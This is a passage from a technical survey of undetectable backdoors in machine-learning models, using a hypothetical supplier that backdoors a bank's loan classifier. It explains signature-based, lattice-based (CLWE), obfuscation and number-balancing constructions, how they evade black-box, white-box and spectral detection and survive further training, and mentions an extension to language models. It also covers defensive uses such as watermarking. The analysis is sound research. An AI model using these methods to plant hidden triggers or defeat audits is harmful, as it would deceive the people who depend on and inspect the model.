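Any given input satisfies an $n$-bit checksum with probability $2^{-n}$. With 20 bits, that is about one in a million, which is too high. A tester who sent a million random queries would have about a 61% chance of hitting the checksum, and a service that handled ten million inputs a day would trigger the backdoor by accident about ten times a day. With 128 bits, a tester who sent a billion queries a second for a century would have a chance of about one in $10^{20}$. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help, because each one rules out only one of the $2^{128}$ equally likely strings. A long checksum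 is therefore already black-box undetectable, without assuming that any problem is computationally hard.

This backdoor is weak because its secret is easy to learn. Anyone who reads the network can find the secret string and use the backdoor, and so can anyone who sees enough triggered inputs. Someone who already knows how the coordinates are grouped needs only one triggered input, since the string can be read from its groups. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler backdoor that looks for a password in the least significant bits of the input, and it has the same two weaknesses. Storing only the output of a one-way function on the password would hide the password from people who read the network, but the first triggered input would still reveal it.

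### Replacing the checksum with a signature

With a digital signature, the classifier can recognise triggered inputs without containing the secret needed to make them. Goldwasser and colleagues split each input into three parts: a long part $w$, a single bit $y$, and a final part $\sigma$ with the length of a signature, $n$ bits. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

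where $h$ is the original classifier. The backdoor key is the secret signing key. Activate sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $w$ and $y$ together, and writes the signature over the last $n$ bits, so it changes at most $n+1$ bits.

The input must be large enough to hide a signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits, which would not fit into the last digits of a loan amount. In an image, the attacker can spread the signature over the least significant bits of a few hundred colour values, where nobody would see it.

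The backdoor is black-box undetectable because any successful tester could be used to forge signatures. The classifiers $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who can tell them apart by querying must sometimes send such an input. Anyone could run this tester, check each query with the public key and pick out the valid signature, which would be a forgery. But a computationally bounded attacker can forge a signature with only negligible probability. The same reasoning shows that the backdoored classifier is as accurate as the original, because if ordinary inputs often carried valid signatures, one could forge signatures just by collecting data.

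Reading the model doesn't help anyone find an input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ, since the public key lets them check signatures but not produce them. The checksum doesn't provide this protection. The construction also needs only ordinary one-way functions. Garg and colleagues needed exponentially hard ones to keep their signatures very short, whereas here a signature only has to fit into the input.

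Signatures also make the backdoor non-replicable, which means that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The definition compares two observers who both have the classifier, one of whom can also ask the key holder to trigger any inputs they choose. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get different labels, without reusing a triggered input they were given. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to the key holder raises the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. The ban on reuse has to cover both inputs, but the printed definition applies it to only one, so an observer could win by swapping the order of a pair they had received.

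The definition is comparative because many classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find, with or without a backdoor. To prove that the signature backdoor satisfies the definition, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the observer without help can imitate the observer with help. It generates its own key pair, puts the public key into the classifier and signs whatever inputs it wants triggered. If this leads to a new pair of inputs, neither can carry a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the original classifier, so it works just as well without the backdoor.

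The signature scheme has to be strongly unforgeable, so that nobody can produce even a second valid signature on a message that the key holder has already signed. Otherwise, a customer could turn one triggered input into others. Someone who buys a triggered input from Snoogle can then submit it again, but cannot adapt it for a friend whose details differ. The customer cannot change the answer either, because the signature covers $y$.

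### Why robustness becomes hard to certify

Suppose that some training method always returned perfectly robust classifiers, with no adversarial examples. Snoogle could run this method, add the signature check and deliver a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example at most $n+1$ bits away. An auditor who can only query the classifiers will certify both kinds at the same rate, up to a negligible difference. Such an auditor could avoid certifying backdoored classifiers only by refusing practically all the robust ones too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to any robust training method invented in the future, because it uses no details of the method.

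The signature backdoor is hidden only from auditors who cannot look inside the model. An auditor who reads the weights can see the signature check and refuse to certify the model. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the argument to these auditors with a different backdoor, which is white-box undetectable, meaning that it stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights, but works only for certain training methods. Instead of certifying the delivered classifier, a user can modify it, for example by averaging its answers over noisy copies of each input.

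The backdoored classifier is still robust by Garg and colleagues' measure. In their game, a bounded attacker without the secret key can win only where the original classifier fails or by forging a signature. If the original is perfectly robust and has an ordinary risk of $\alpha$, the backdoored classifier's computational risk is at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount. An unbounded attacker can win on every input by searching for a signature that produces the wrong answer, which takes at most $n+1$ changes to the input. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their construction as a model whose adversarial examples exist but cannot be found efficiently.

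This robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the key. The game's challenger trains a new classifier each time, so no attacker can have the secret key in advance. But once Snoogle has delivered a classifier, there is a short, fast program that defeats it, which is Activate with the secret key written into it. Garg and colleagues' classifier doesn't have this weakness, because each new input comes with a new key pair. A low computational risk therefore protects the bank from attackers who lack the key, but not from Snoogle or its customers.

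The backdoor also gives Snoogle less of an advantage if the original classifier is easy to fool. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that Goldwasser and colleagues do not analyse whether someone without the key could find adversarial examples as strong as those the backdoor provides. If applicants can already get loans approved by changing a few harmless details themselves, few will pay Snoogle for the same service.

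### Whether further training removes the backdoor

The bank might train the delivered network a little further on its own data to try to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would affect the loss, a measure of the network's errors. The bank has no triggered inputs, so the signature check fails on every example. If the last unit of the check gives a constant output whenever it is off, small changes to the weights inside the check don't affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged while it trains the rest of the network normally.

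They also prove a more general theorem. Any network $N$ can be converted into a network $N'$ that computes the same function, has one more layer and is larger by only a constant factor, and whose weights $\mathbf{w}$ satisfy

$$\nabla \ell(\mathbf{w}) = 0$$

for every loss $\ell$. Since the gradient is zero, gradient descent never changes $N'$, however long it runs.

The new network consists of three copies of $N$ followed by a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can alter only that copy's answer, and the other two outvote it. The voting unit adds the three answers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the total is at least 3/2. Because the copies always agree, the total is either 0 or 3, so a small change to the voting unit's own weights makes no difference either. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight on its own, so it is zero.

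The proof covers losses that depend on the weights only through the network's answers. Many training set-ups add weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty's gradient is not zero, so training would keep shrinking the weights and could eventually change what the network does. Adding random noise to all the weights at once could also break the network, because the noise may alter two copies.

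Inspection would easily expose a network of this kind, because three identical copies feeding a vote are conspicuous in the weights. The trainer might disguise the copies by reordering their units, but the first time the bank tried to train the network further, it would still notice that the loss never changed. A backdoor in which only the signature check stays fixed is harder to notice, since the classifier learns as expected and honestly trained networks can also contain units that never switch on.

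Retraining from scratch would remove the signature check, because it replaces all the weights, including those that encode the public key. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes backdoors that survive retraining because they are built into the architecture, the layout of operations, which stays the same when the weights change. A victim who reuses published code for such an architecture also gets the backdoor.

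### What someone reading the model can see

Goldwasser and colleagues state that they make no effort to hide the signature scheme from a white-box tester. Someone who reads the model finds a second circuit beside the classifier, which contains a fixed public key and can override the classifier's answer. The reader still cannot produce a trigger but can easily disable the backdoor by cutting out the circuit. Or the bank can keep the circuit and use it to catch Snoogle's customers, since any application with a valid signature must have come from the key holder.

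The circuit might be less obvious than it sounds, because it consists of the same kinds of units as the rest of the network. Simple threshold units can be combined to compute any logical function, so a neural network can check signatures. The check doesn't need many layers, because the attacker can include a full record of the verification calculation in the signature. The network then only has to confirm that each step follows from the ones before, and it can do this for all steps at once.

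For one signature scheme, whose security rests on the hardness of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), Goldwasser and colleagues work out a check with four layers. A signature $\sigma$ on a message $m$ is valid if

$$m A_i \sigma = y_i \pmod q$$

for every $i$, where the matrices $A_i$ and the numbers $y_i$ belong to the public key. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. The second forms the required sums, subtracts $y_i$ and applies a sine function, which is close to zero exactly when the result is close to a multiple of $q$. The third tests whether each sine is small enough, and the fourth whether all of them are. Goldwasser and colleagues think that this resembles a naturally trained network more than a general-purpose circuit does, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. It can also be large. With a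 message and a signature of 1,000 bits each, the first layer needs a million units.

People may overlook a backdoor even when they can read its code. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a test in which 14 participants compared clean and backdoored code for Qwen3-VL and BLIP, two models that process images and text. Before they knew about the backdoors, 8 preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL and 10 preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. After a warning of a possible backdoor, only one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several flagged harmless code instead. The group was small, and a signature check with a long public key might well stand out more than the code in this test. But the result suggests that the bank should not rely on a quick read-through to find a backdoor.

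### A working version and its defensive uses

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They left the classifier, a standard network called ResNet-18, unchanged and placed a separate signature verifier beside it. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker writes a short text, the image's true label, and a signature on both into the least significant bits of certain pixels. A decoder reads those bits from every image, and if they contain a valid signature, the system replaces the classifier's top answer with a wrong one.

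On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier's accuracy was 92.26% on clean images and 0.80% on triggered ones. The second figure is far below the 10% expected from random guessing because the system is designed to give a wrong answer when triggered. On ImageNet, a larger set with a thousand classes, accuracy fell from 80.11% to 1.03%. When the signature was misplaced by even one pixel, the backdoor stayed inactive and accuracy did not fall.

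The main drawback was the extra running time. With Dilithium2, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, decoding an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying it with ResNet-18. Dilithium2 signatures are about 19,000 bits long and do not fit into a CIFAR-10 image. The decoder has to check every input for a signature, so processing ordinary images is slow too. Black-box undetectability is defined only in terms of the model's answers, but a real tester could also time them and would notice such a delay.

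Ngo and colleagues also depart from Goldwasser and colleagues' construction in a way that seems to make their backdoor replicable. The original signature covers the rest of the input, but theirs covers only the text and label stored with it in the image's least significant bits. Anyone who obtains one triggered image could therefore copy all of those bits into another image of the same size, and the verifier would accept them. Signing the image's remaining bits as well would prevent this.

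A model's owner can also use the same verifier. For watermarking, Ngo and colleagues choose 100 images of handwritten digits and use a secret key to assign each a label unrelated to its content. With valid signatures, the model gives all 100 labels, which no unrelated model would do. Without them, it matches 14% of the labels on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. In a second application, the model works properly only for users with a valid key. Everyone else gets an accuracy of 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about the same as guessing. In a third, each of 100 customers gets a copy with its own set of secret labels, so the owner can trace a leaked copy. Each copy matched all of its own labels and at most 23% of any other customer's.

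Ngo and colleagues claim these protections only against people who can query the model but not see inside it. They also acknowledge that the watermark does not stop someone from training a new model on the old one's outputs. A more basic problem is that the thief in their watermarking scenario has stolen the model itself, and so can see the verifier and delete it, leaving a working classifier without a watermark. Their proof that the watermark survives changes to the classifier assumes the verifier stays in place.

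Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a proof of ownership that avoids this problem, because their backdoor lies in the network's first layer of weights and has no separate circuit to delete. The owner proves authorship by revealing a secret vector, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs. But revealing the vector also reveals the backdoor, so the basic version works only once. To make it reusable, they propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that the owner knows the vector without disclosing it. An owner with a signature backdoor can instead sign a new input for each proof.

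## Hiding a backdoor in the random numbers used for training

Anyone who can read a model with a signature backdoor can find the signature check and remove it. The white-box undetectable backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues has no such check, and it stays hidden even from an efficient tester who has both the model and its training data. It works only for training methods that draw some of the model's weights at random and never adjust them.

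Snoogle runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and changes only how it draws the random weights. It replaces the usual distribution with one that looks the same to every efficient tester but contains a hidden regularity, and knowing that regularity is the backdoor key.

### Random Fourier features

The main example is a method called random Fourier features, which Goldwasser and colleagues take from Rahimi and Recht. It produces a network with one hidden layer:

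$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For an input with $d$ coordinates, each $g_i$ consists of $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each cosine is one feature of the input. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$ and can use any method for learning a linear classifier.

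The random features work because, on average, they measure how close two inputs are. With enough features, the network performs about as well as a much slower method that compares inputs directly using a similarity measure called a Gaussian kernel. The similarity of two inputs at distance $r$ is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and below 0.01 at a distance of 0.5. The number of features needed grows slightly faster than $d$.

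### Continuous Learning With Errors

The hidden regularity comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Someone picks a secret direction, given by a vector $s$ of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, and publishes many pairs $(y,z)$. Each $y$ is a vector of $n$ independent standard normal draws, and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1, \qquad e\sim\mathcal N(0,\beta^2).$$

"Mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part, so 7.53 becomes 0.53. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly $z$ cycles between 0 and 1 as $y$ moves along the secret direction, and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number unrelated to $y$.

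In *Continuous LWE*, Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced the problem as a continuous version of Learning With Errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain noise. Without the noise, an efficient algorithm finds the secret. They proved that the continuous problem is hard when $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ and $\gamma/\beta$ is at most polynomial in $n$, provided that certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. One is to decide whether the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer by at least some polynomial factor. Another is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible.

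The proof shows that an efficient algorithm for random CLWE problems would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems on every lattice. It therefore only has to assume that the lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms on some lattices, which is much safer than assuming that a particular kind of random problem is hard.

*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) removed the need for quantum computers from the argument by reducing ordinary Learning With Errors directly to the continuous version (CLWE). Lattice problems now need only be hard for ordinary computers. The classical proof guarantees less security for a given size, because it turns lattices of dimension $\sqrt n$ into CLWE problems of dimension $n$. It therefore guarantees only that a CLWE problem with 10,000 dimensions is at least as hard as a lattice problem with 100.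 *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) cites both the quantum and classical proofs to justify using the same assumption.

To get weights for a network, Goldwasser and colleagues in effect keep only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to 1/2 and discard $z$. The remaining vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to the secret direction, which Bruna and colleagues call "Gaussian pancakes". With $n=100$ and $\gamma=20$, the layers are 0.05 apart, so about 80 of them lie within two standard deviations of the centre. In every direction perpendicular to the secret one, the vectors still follow a normal distribution.

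### How the key flips every feature

The backdoor key is the vector $\omega=\gamma s$. Because of the layers, the inner product $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is very close to a whole number plus one half for every feature. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding $\omega$ to the input.

If $\langle g_1,x\rangle+b_1=0.10$, the feature's value is $\cos(2\pi\cdot0.10)=0.81$. If also $\langle g_1,\omega\rangle=7.5$, adding the key $\omega$ to $x$ changes 0.10 to 7.60. The seven full periods leave the cosine unchanged and the remaining half period flips its sign, so the new value is $\cos(2\pi\cdot0.60)=-0.81$.

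A second feature might start at 0.30, where its value is $-0.31$, and have $\langle g_2,\omega\rangle=-3.5$. The change moves it to $-3.20$, where its value is 0.31. With output weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the network's total is $0.8\cdot0.81-0.6\cdot0.31=0.46$ before the change and $-0.46$ after it. Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, whatever the output weights are. Training these weights with a method that guarantees a robust linear classifier therefore does not prevent the sign change.

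The inner products are not exactly half-integers, because the layers have some thickness. If each inner product is off by at most $\tau$, each feature is off by at most $2\pi\tau$. If the output weights have Euclidean norm 1, the weighted sum of the features is then off by at most $2\pi\tau\sqrt m$, which is about 0.0006 for 10,000 features and $\tau = 10^{-6}$. When the noise $\beta$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the chance that a given inner product is off by more than $\tau$ is below $10^{-21}$.

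The flip could fail for an input whose total is closer to zero than this error. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the total is never closer to zero than one over some polynomial in $m$, and choose a smaller $\tau$ than that. They remark that the attacker could flip any inputs nearer the boundary with the usual methods for finding adversarial examples.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one only reverses the answer. Adding the key to a loan application gets it approved if the bank would have refused it, and refused if the bank would have approved it. This is only a minor inconvenience for Snoogle, which has the classifier and can check the answer before adding the key.

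### Why no efficient test can find it

The proof is a reduction, which turns any successful test for the backdoor into an algorithm for a problem believed to be hard. Suppose the bank had an efficient test that flagged 55% of backdoored models but only 45% of honest ones. Someone with $m$ vectors who wanted to know whether they were ordinary normal vectors or came from the pancake distribution could then proceed as follows:

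1. Use the vectors as $g_1,\dots,g_m$.
2. Draw the numbers $b_i$ at random and train the output weights on the data in the usual way.
3. Run the bank's test on the finished network.

This procedure is exactly honest training if the vectors are ordinary, and exactly what Snoogle does if they come from the pancake distribution. The test therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage of ten percentage points.

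The bank's test would also solve CLWE. Given a set of pairs $(y,z)$, one can keep the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to 1/2 and run the test on them. These vectors form pancakes if $z$ carries the secret, and remain ordinary normal vectors if $z$ is unrelated to $y$. By the result of Bruna and colleagues, the test would then yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the lattice problems.

The argument covers every efficient test. Seeing the training data does not help the tester, because Snoogle chooses the key without looking at the data. But a tester with unlimited computing power could try one direction after another until the layers appeared, so the backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable.

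Many practical detectors use spectral methods, which look for directions in which weights or internal activations vary unusually. These methods fail here because the layers are so closely spaced that their effects on the variance cancel almost perfectly. With $\gamma=20$, the variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than $10^{-3000}$. Bruna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the secret from the variances, but its running time grows as $\exp(\gamma^2)$, which is exponential in $n$ when $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that algorithms relying only on statistical averages need more than polynomially many queries for closely related problems.

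### How large the change to the input is

The change to the input is the key, which has length $\gamma$. If the secret direction involved all $d$ coordinates, the attacker would have to alter every one, and the change would have length at least $2\sqrt d$. To shorten it, Goldwasser and colleagues plant the layers in only $k=d^{\varepsilon}$ randomly chosen coordinates, where the constant $\varepsilon$ can be as small as the attacker likes, and fill the others with ordinary normal draws. The key is then zero outside the chosen coordinates and has length $2\sqrt k$.

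For example, with a million coordinates and $\varepsilon=1/3$, the attacker changes 100 coordinates by about 2 each, for a total Euclidean distance of 20. The extra coordinates don't weaken the proof, since anyone can add random numbers to a CLWE problem. But the proof now relies on the hardness of the problem in $k$ dimensions instead of $d$, and the theorem guarantees security only as $d$ grows, not at any particular size. With 10,000 coordinates and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the key would involve only two or three coordinates, and a tester could try every combination.

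A shorter key might be possible under a stronger assumption. Gupte and colleagues show that if Learning With Errors takes nearly exponential time to solve, CLWE remains hard for $\gamma$ only a little above $\sqrt{\log n}$. $\gamma$ could not go much lower, because the variance algorithm would then run in polynomial time.

The change is small compared with $\sqrt d$, but not compared with the distances over which inputs count as similar. Under the Gaussian kernel, inputs 0.5 apart are practically unrelated, and the key is at least four times that long. Even an honest network may therefore give unrelated answers before and after a change of this size. In small-scale tests, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* found no detectable difference between backdoored and honest models, but a random fake key flipped about 49% of the predictions. An applicant without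 the key could thus expect to succeed after a few random attempts, so the main benefit of buying the key from Snoogle is certainty. The tests used at most 128 input coordinates, a size at which nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard.

Multiplying all inputs by a constant would make the key shorter relative to them, but it would also push genuine inputs further apart. The network would then treat them as less similar and need more training examples.

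### A version for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same method to a network of ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Given an input $x$ of length 1, the network averages $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i,x\rangle)$ over $m$ random weight vectors $g_i$ and outputs "yes" if the average exceeds a threshold, the only parameter that training sets.

The dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors from $\mathcal N(0,I+\theta\nu\nu^{\top})$, where $\nu$ is a secret unit vector with few non-zero coordinates. The variance is $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input. This makes the input's inner products with the weight vectors vary more, which raises the average of their positive parts. For example, with $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=3$, the average for an ordinary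 input at right angles to $\nu$ rises from about 0.40 to about 1.74. This backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes".

The backdoor's secrecy depends on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting a direction of raised variance that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. In a network where each pair of people are friends with probability 1/2, the task is to tell whether someone has secretly added friendships to make a group of $k$ people all friends with one another. In a random network of a million people, the largest group of mutual friends has fewer than 40 members, so a planted group of 100 can be detected in principle. But nobody knows an efficient way to detect a planted group much smaller than the square root of the number of people, which here is 1,000.

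Both are average-case assumptions, which state that random problems of a certain kind are hard. For lattices, a proof connects the random problems to the hardest cases of another problem, but these two assumptions have no such proof. A method that worked on most random networks would refute the planted clique assumption, even if it failed on unusual ones.

The parameters that Goldwasser and colleagues give for this version also seem too generous. They allow the secret to occupy fewer than $\sqrt d$ coordinates when the number of features is proportional to $d$ and $\theta$ is a constant. Suppose there are a million coordinates and a million features, $\theta=1$, and the secret is spread evenly over 100 coordinates. Each of these 100 then has a variance of 1.01, whereas chance typically moves a measured variance by only about 0.0014. A tester could find most of them by computing the variance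 of each coordinate separately. To escape this test, the attacker would have to spread the secret over more than about $\sqrt d$ coordinates.

The key also gives its holder little advantage. In an honest network of this kind, the average is proportional to the length of the input. Adding any vector of length 3 at right angles to the input raises the average from 0.40 to 1.26, so anyone can get a "yes" by submitting a longer input. The bank could block both tricks by rejecting inputs whose length is not 1. Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the construction, and it is best read as an illustration that the recipe does not depend on cosines or lattices.

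### What the backdoor gives up

The random Fourier features backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone with a triggered input and its original can subtract the original to get the key, which works on every other input. The first customer to buy an altered loan application from Snoogle can therefore resell the service. The bank can also use the key as evidence. It only has to check that $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is close to a half-integer for every feature, which would practically never happen by chance. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* adds that a bank that keeps its past inputs might notice the same difference recurring between otherwise unrelated inputs.

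The two constructions of 2022 compare as follows:

| | Signature backdoor | Random Fourier features backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access it resists | Queries only | Full view of weights and training data |
| Replicability | Non-replicable | Replicable from one triggered input and its original |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Models covered | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Cosine networks with one hidden layer and an untrained, random first layer |

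The last row gives the main limitation. Most neural networks have many layers and begin with random weights, but training then adjusts all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive this training. The 2026 implementation did not test whether it does.

Whether the backdoor survives retraining probably depends on which weights the bank retrains. Retraining only the output weights leaves it intact, because the key still flips every feature. Changing the first layer is more likely to break it. With a key of length 20, changing a vector $g_i$ by 1% in a random direction typically moves $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ by about 0.2, a large part of the half-period that the flip depends on. But gradient descent does not move weights in random directions, so this doesn't show that ordinary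 training would remove the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. They suggest starting with the signature backdoor and obfuscating the model, which means rewriting it so that nobody can understand how it works. This might make the signature check harder to remove, but they warn that the standard guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, is too weak on its own to make the backdoor white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later took up this approach for deeper networks.

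## Extending undetectable backdoors to deep and pretrained networks

Four later papers try to extend white-box undetectable backdoors to deep or pretrained networks, which the 2022 constructions do not cover. Each still relies on something that ordinary deep networks lack, either in the backdoored model or in the honest models it is compared with.

### Networks rewritten by obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues hide a signature check by obfuscating the whole network without changing the function it computes. They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The guarantee applies to Boolean circuits, so they convert the network into one, obfuscate it and convert the result back into a network.

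The obfuscation guarantee does not directly apply to a clean classifier and a backdoored one, because their outputs differ on triggered inputs. Cryptographers usually handle this with a pseudorandom generator $G$. Suppose the backdoor activates only if part of the input is a seed $s$ with $G(s)=t$, where $t$ is a string written into the network. If $t$ is truly random and much longer than the seed, almost certainly no seed produces it. The backdoor then never activates, so the network computes the same function as a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two look alike if they have the same size. If Snoogle instead picks a secret $s$ and sets $t=G(s)$, the backdoor works, but no efficient tester can distinguish this $t$ from a random string. Adding a signature check after the seed check makes the backdoor non-replicable, because a customer who has learned the seed still cannot sign a new input.

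Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, Snoogle can plant a backdoor in the output of any training method that ends with an obfuscation step. The backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that neither 2022 construction achieves. They also extend the method to language models, whose text input has no least significant bits in which to hide a key. For this extension, they assume access to a steganographic function, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text.

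The theorem holds only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too. Undetectability is defined by comparing Snoogle's model with the one an honest trainer would have delivered. If honest trainers deliver ordinary networks, the bank can reject Snoogle's network just by noticing that it is a scrambled circuit, without finding the backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume an "honest obfuscated pipeline", in which the supplier trains a model, obfuscates it and releases it. They argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, since the weights can reveal trade secrets and private training data.

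But a supplier with these worries can instead keep the weights and offer the model as a web service, where the signature backdoor is already undetectable. A bank that wants to inspect the weights can insist on a network without obfuscation, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

The computation required is also prohibitive. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes several thousand logic gates, so a network with ten million weights becomes a circuit with tens of billions of gates before obfuscation. Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions of this kind as far from practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own construction purely theoretical and leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough.

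### A near-solution hidden in a random matrix

Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, and their networks can have many layers. The networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of independent standard normal numbers. It has $n$ columns and far fewer rows, $m$, so it compresses the input, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within fixed limits.
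- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The first condition has some precedent, because random compression is a common way to shrink data and roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, because a layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten class scores must give the same scores to some points that lie far apart. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore work with embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

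Their backdoor also differs from the earlier ones in keeping the output almost the same instead of flipping it. The key is a vector $z$ whose entries are all 1 or −1. Adding $z$ to any input barely changes the network's output, so the key holder can produce collisions, pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Adding $50z$ changes the first layer's output 50 times as much as adding $z$ does, but the change is still very small, so the two inputs can look quite different. An attacker could use this against a system that decides whether two images match by comparing their embeddings. The backdoor is less useful to Snoogle, whose customers need to change the answer they get. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

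The key comes from a problem called number balancing, which is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as close to zero as possible. For the numbers 1.31, 0.42, 0.58 and 0.29, using only plus signs gives 2.60, but $1.31-0.42-0.58-0.29$ gives 0.02. In a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the same signs have to balance every row at once. The total of a row is typically about $\sqrt n$. The best choice of signs reduces every total to about $2^{-n/m}$ of that size, but the best known efficient algorithm only reduces them to about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of it. With 1,000 columns and 50 rows, the best choice gives a fraction of about one in a million, and the algorithm gives about 0.22.

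Snoogle can avoid solving the puzzle by choosing the answer first. It picks the signs $z$ at random, then draws random rows that nearly balance under those signs. This makes some matrices more likely than they should be, because a matrix with many good sign choices can arise in more ways. If $N(A)$ is the number of good choices for a matrix $A$, the probability densities satisfy

$$\rho_{\text{planted}}(A)\propto \rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot N(A).$$

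If $N$ were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical. If half of all matrices had 90 good choices and half had 110, planting would produce the second kind 55% of the time instead of 50%, a total variation distance of 0.05.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that $N$ varies little when $n$ is much larger than $m$. The distance between the two distributions is then at most of the order of $\sqrt{(m/n)\log(n/m)}$, apart from a term that vanishes quickly as $m$ grows. The bound also applies to all the weights of the trained models, because Snoogle changes only how it draws the first matrix, and running the same training on two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. Even a tester with unlimited computing power therefore gains little from reading the whole model, but would find the 2022 backdoors.

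The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that nearly reaches the bound. A planted row has almost no component along $z$, so the sum of all the squared entries averages about $mn-m$ instead of $mn$. The test has an advantage of about 0.9 percentage points with a million columns and 1,000 rows, and about 16 points with 784 columns and 256 rows, the size of the first layer in their test network.

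### What hardness still does

Unlike the 2022 constructions, this one hides the backdoor without assuming that any problem is hard. Honest and planted matrices are so similar that most honest matrices must also have near-solutions, and anyone with unlimited time could find one by trying every combination of signs. Hardness instead stops ordinary users from finding one. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm given only the matrix can find a non-zero vector of whole numbers of moderate size that the matrix shrinks nearly as much as $z$.

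The bi-Lipschitz condition extends this to the deep network. The later layers cannot bring distant points close together, so two inputs with nearly the same final output must also have nearly the same first-layer output. An efficient method for finding collisions in the network would therefore also find them in the matrix.

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio. It compares the distance between outputs that no efficient user without the key can get below with the distance that the key holder achieves. A strength above 1 means that the key gives a real advantage. They note that the random Fourier features backdoor has a strength below 1, because people without its key can find better adversarial examples than the key provides. For their own backdoor, the strength is at least of the order of

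$$\frac{\alpha^{d}\,2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\,\gamma^{\,d-1}},$$

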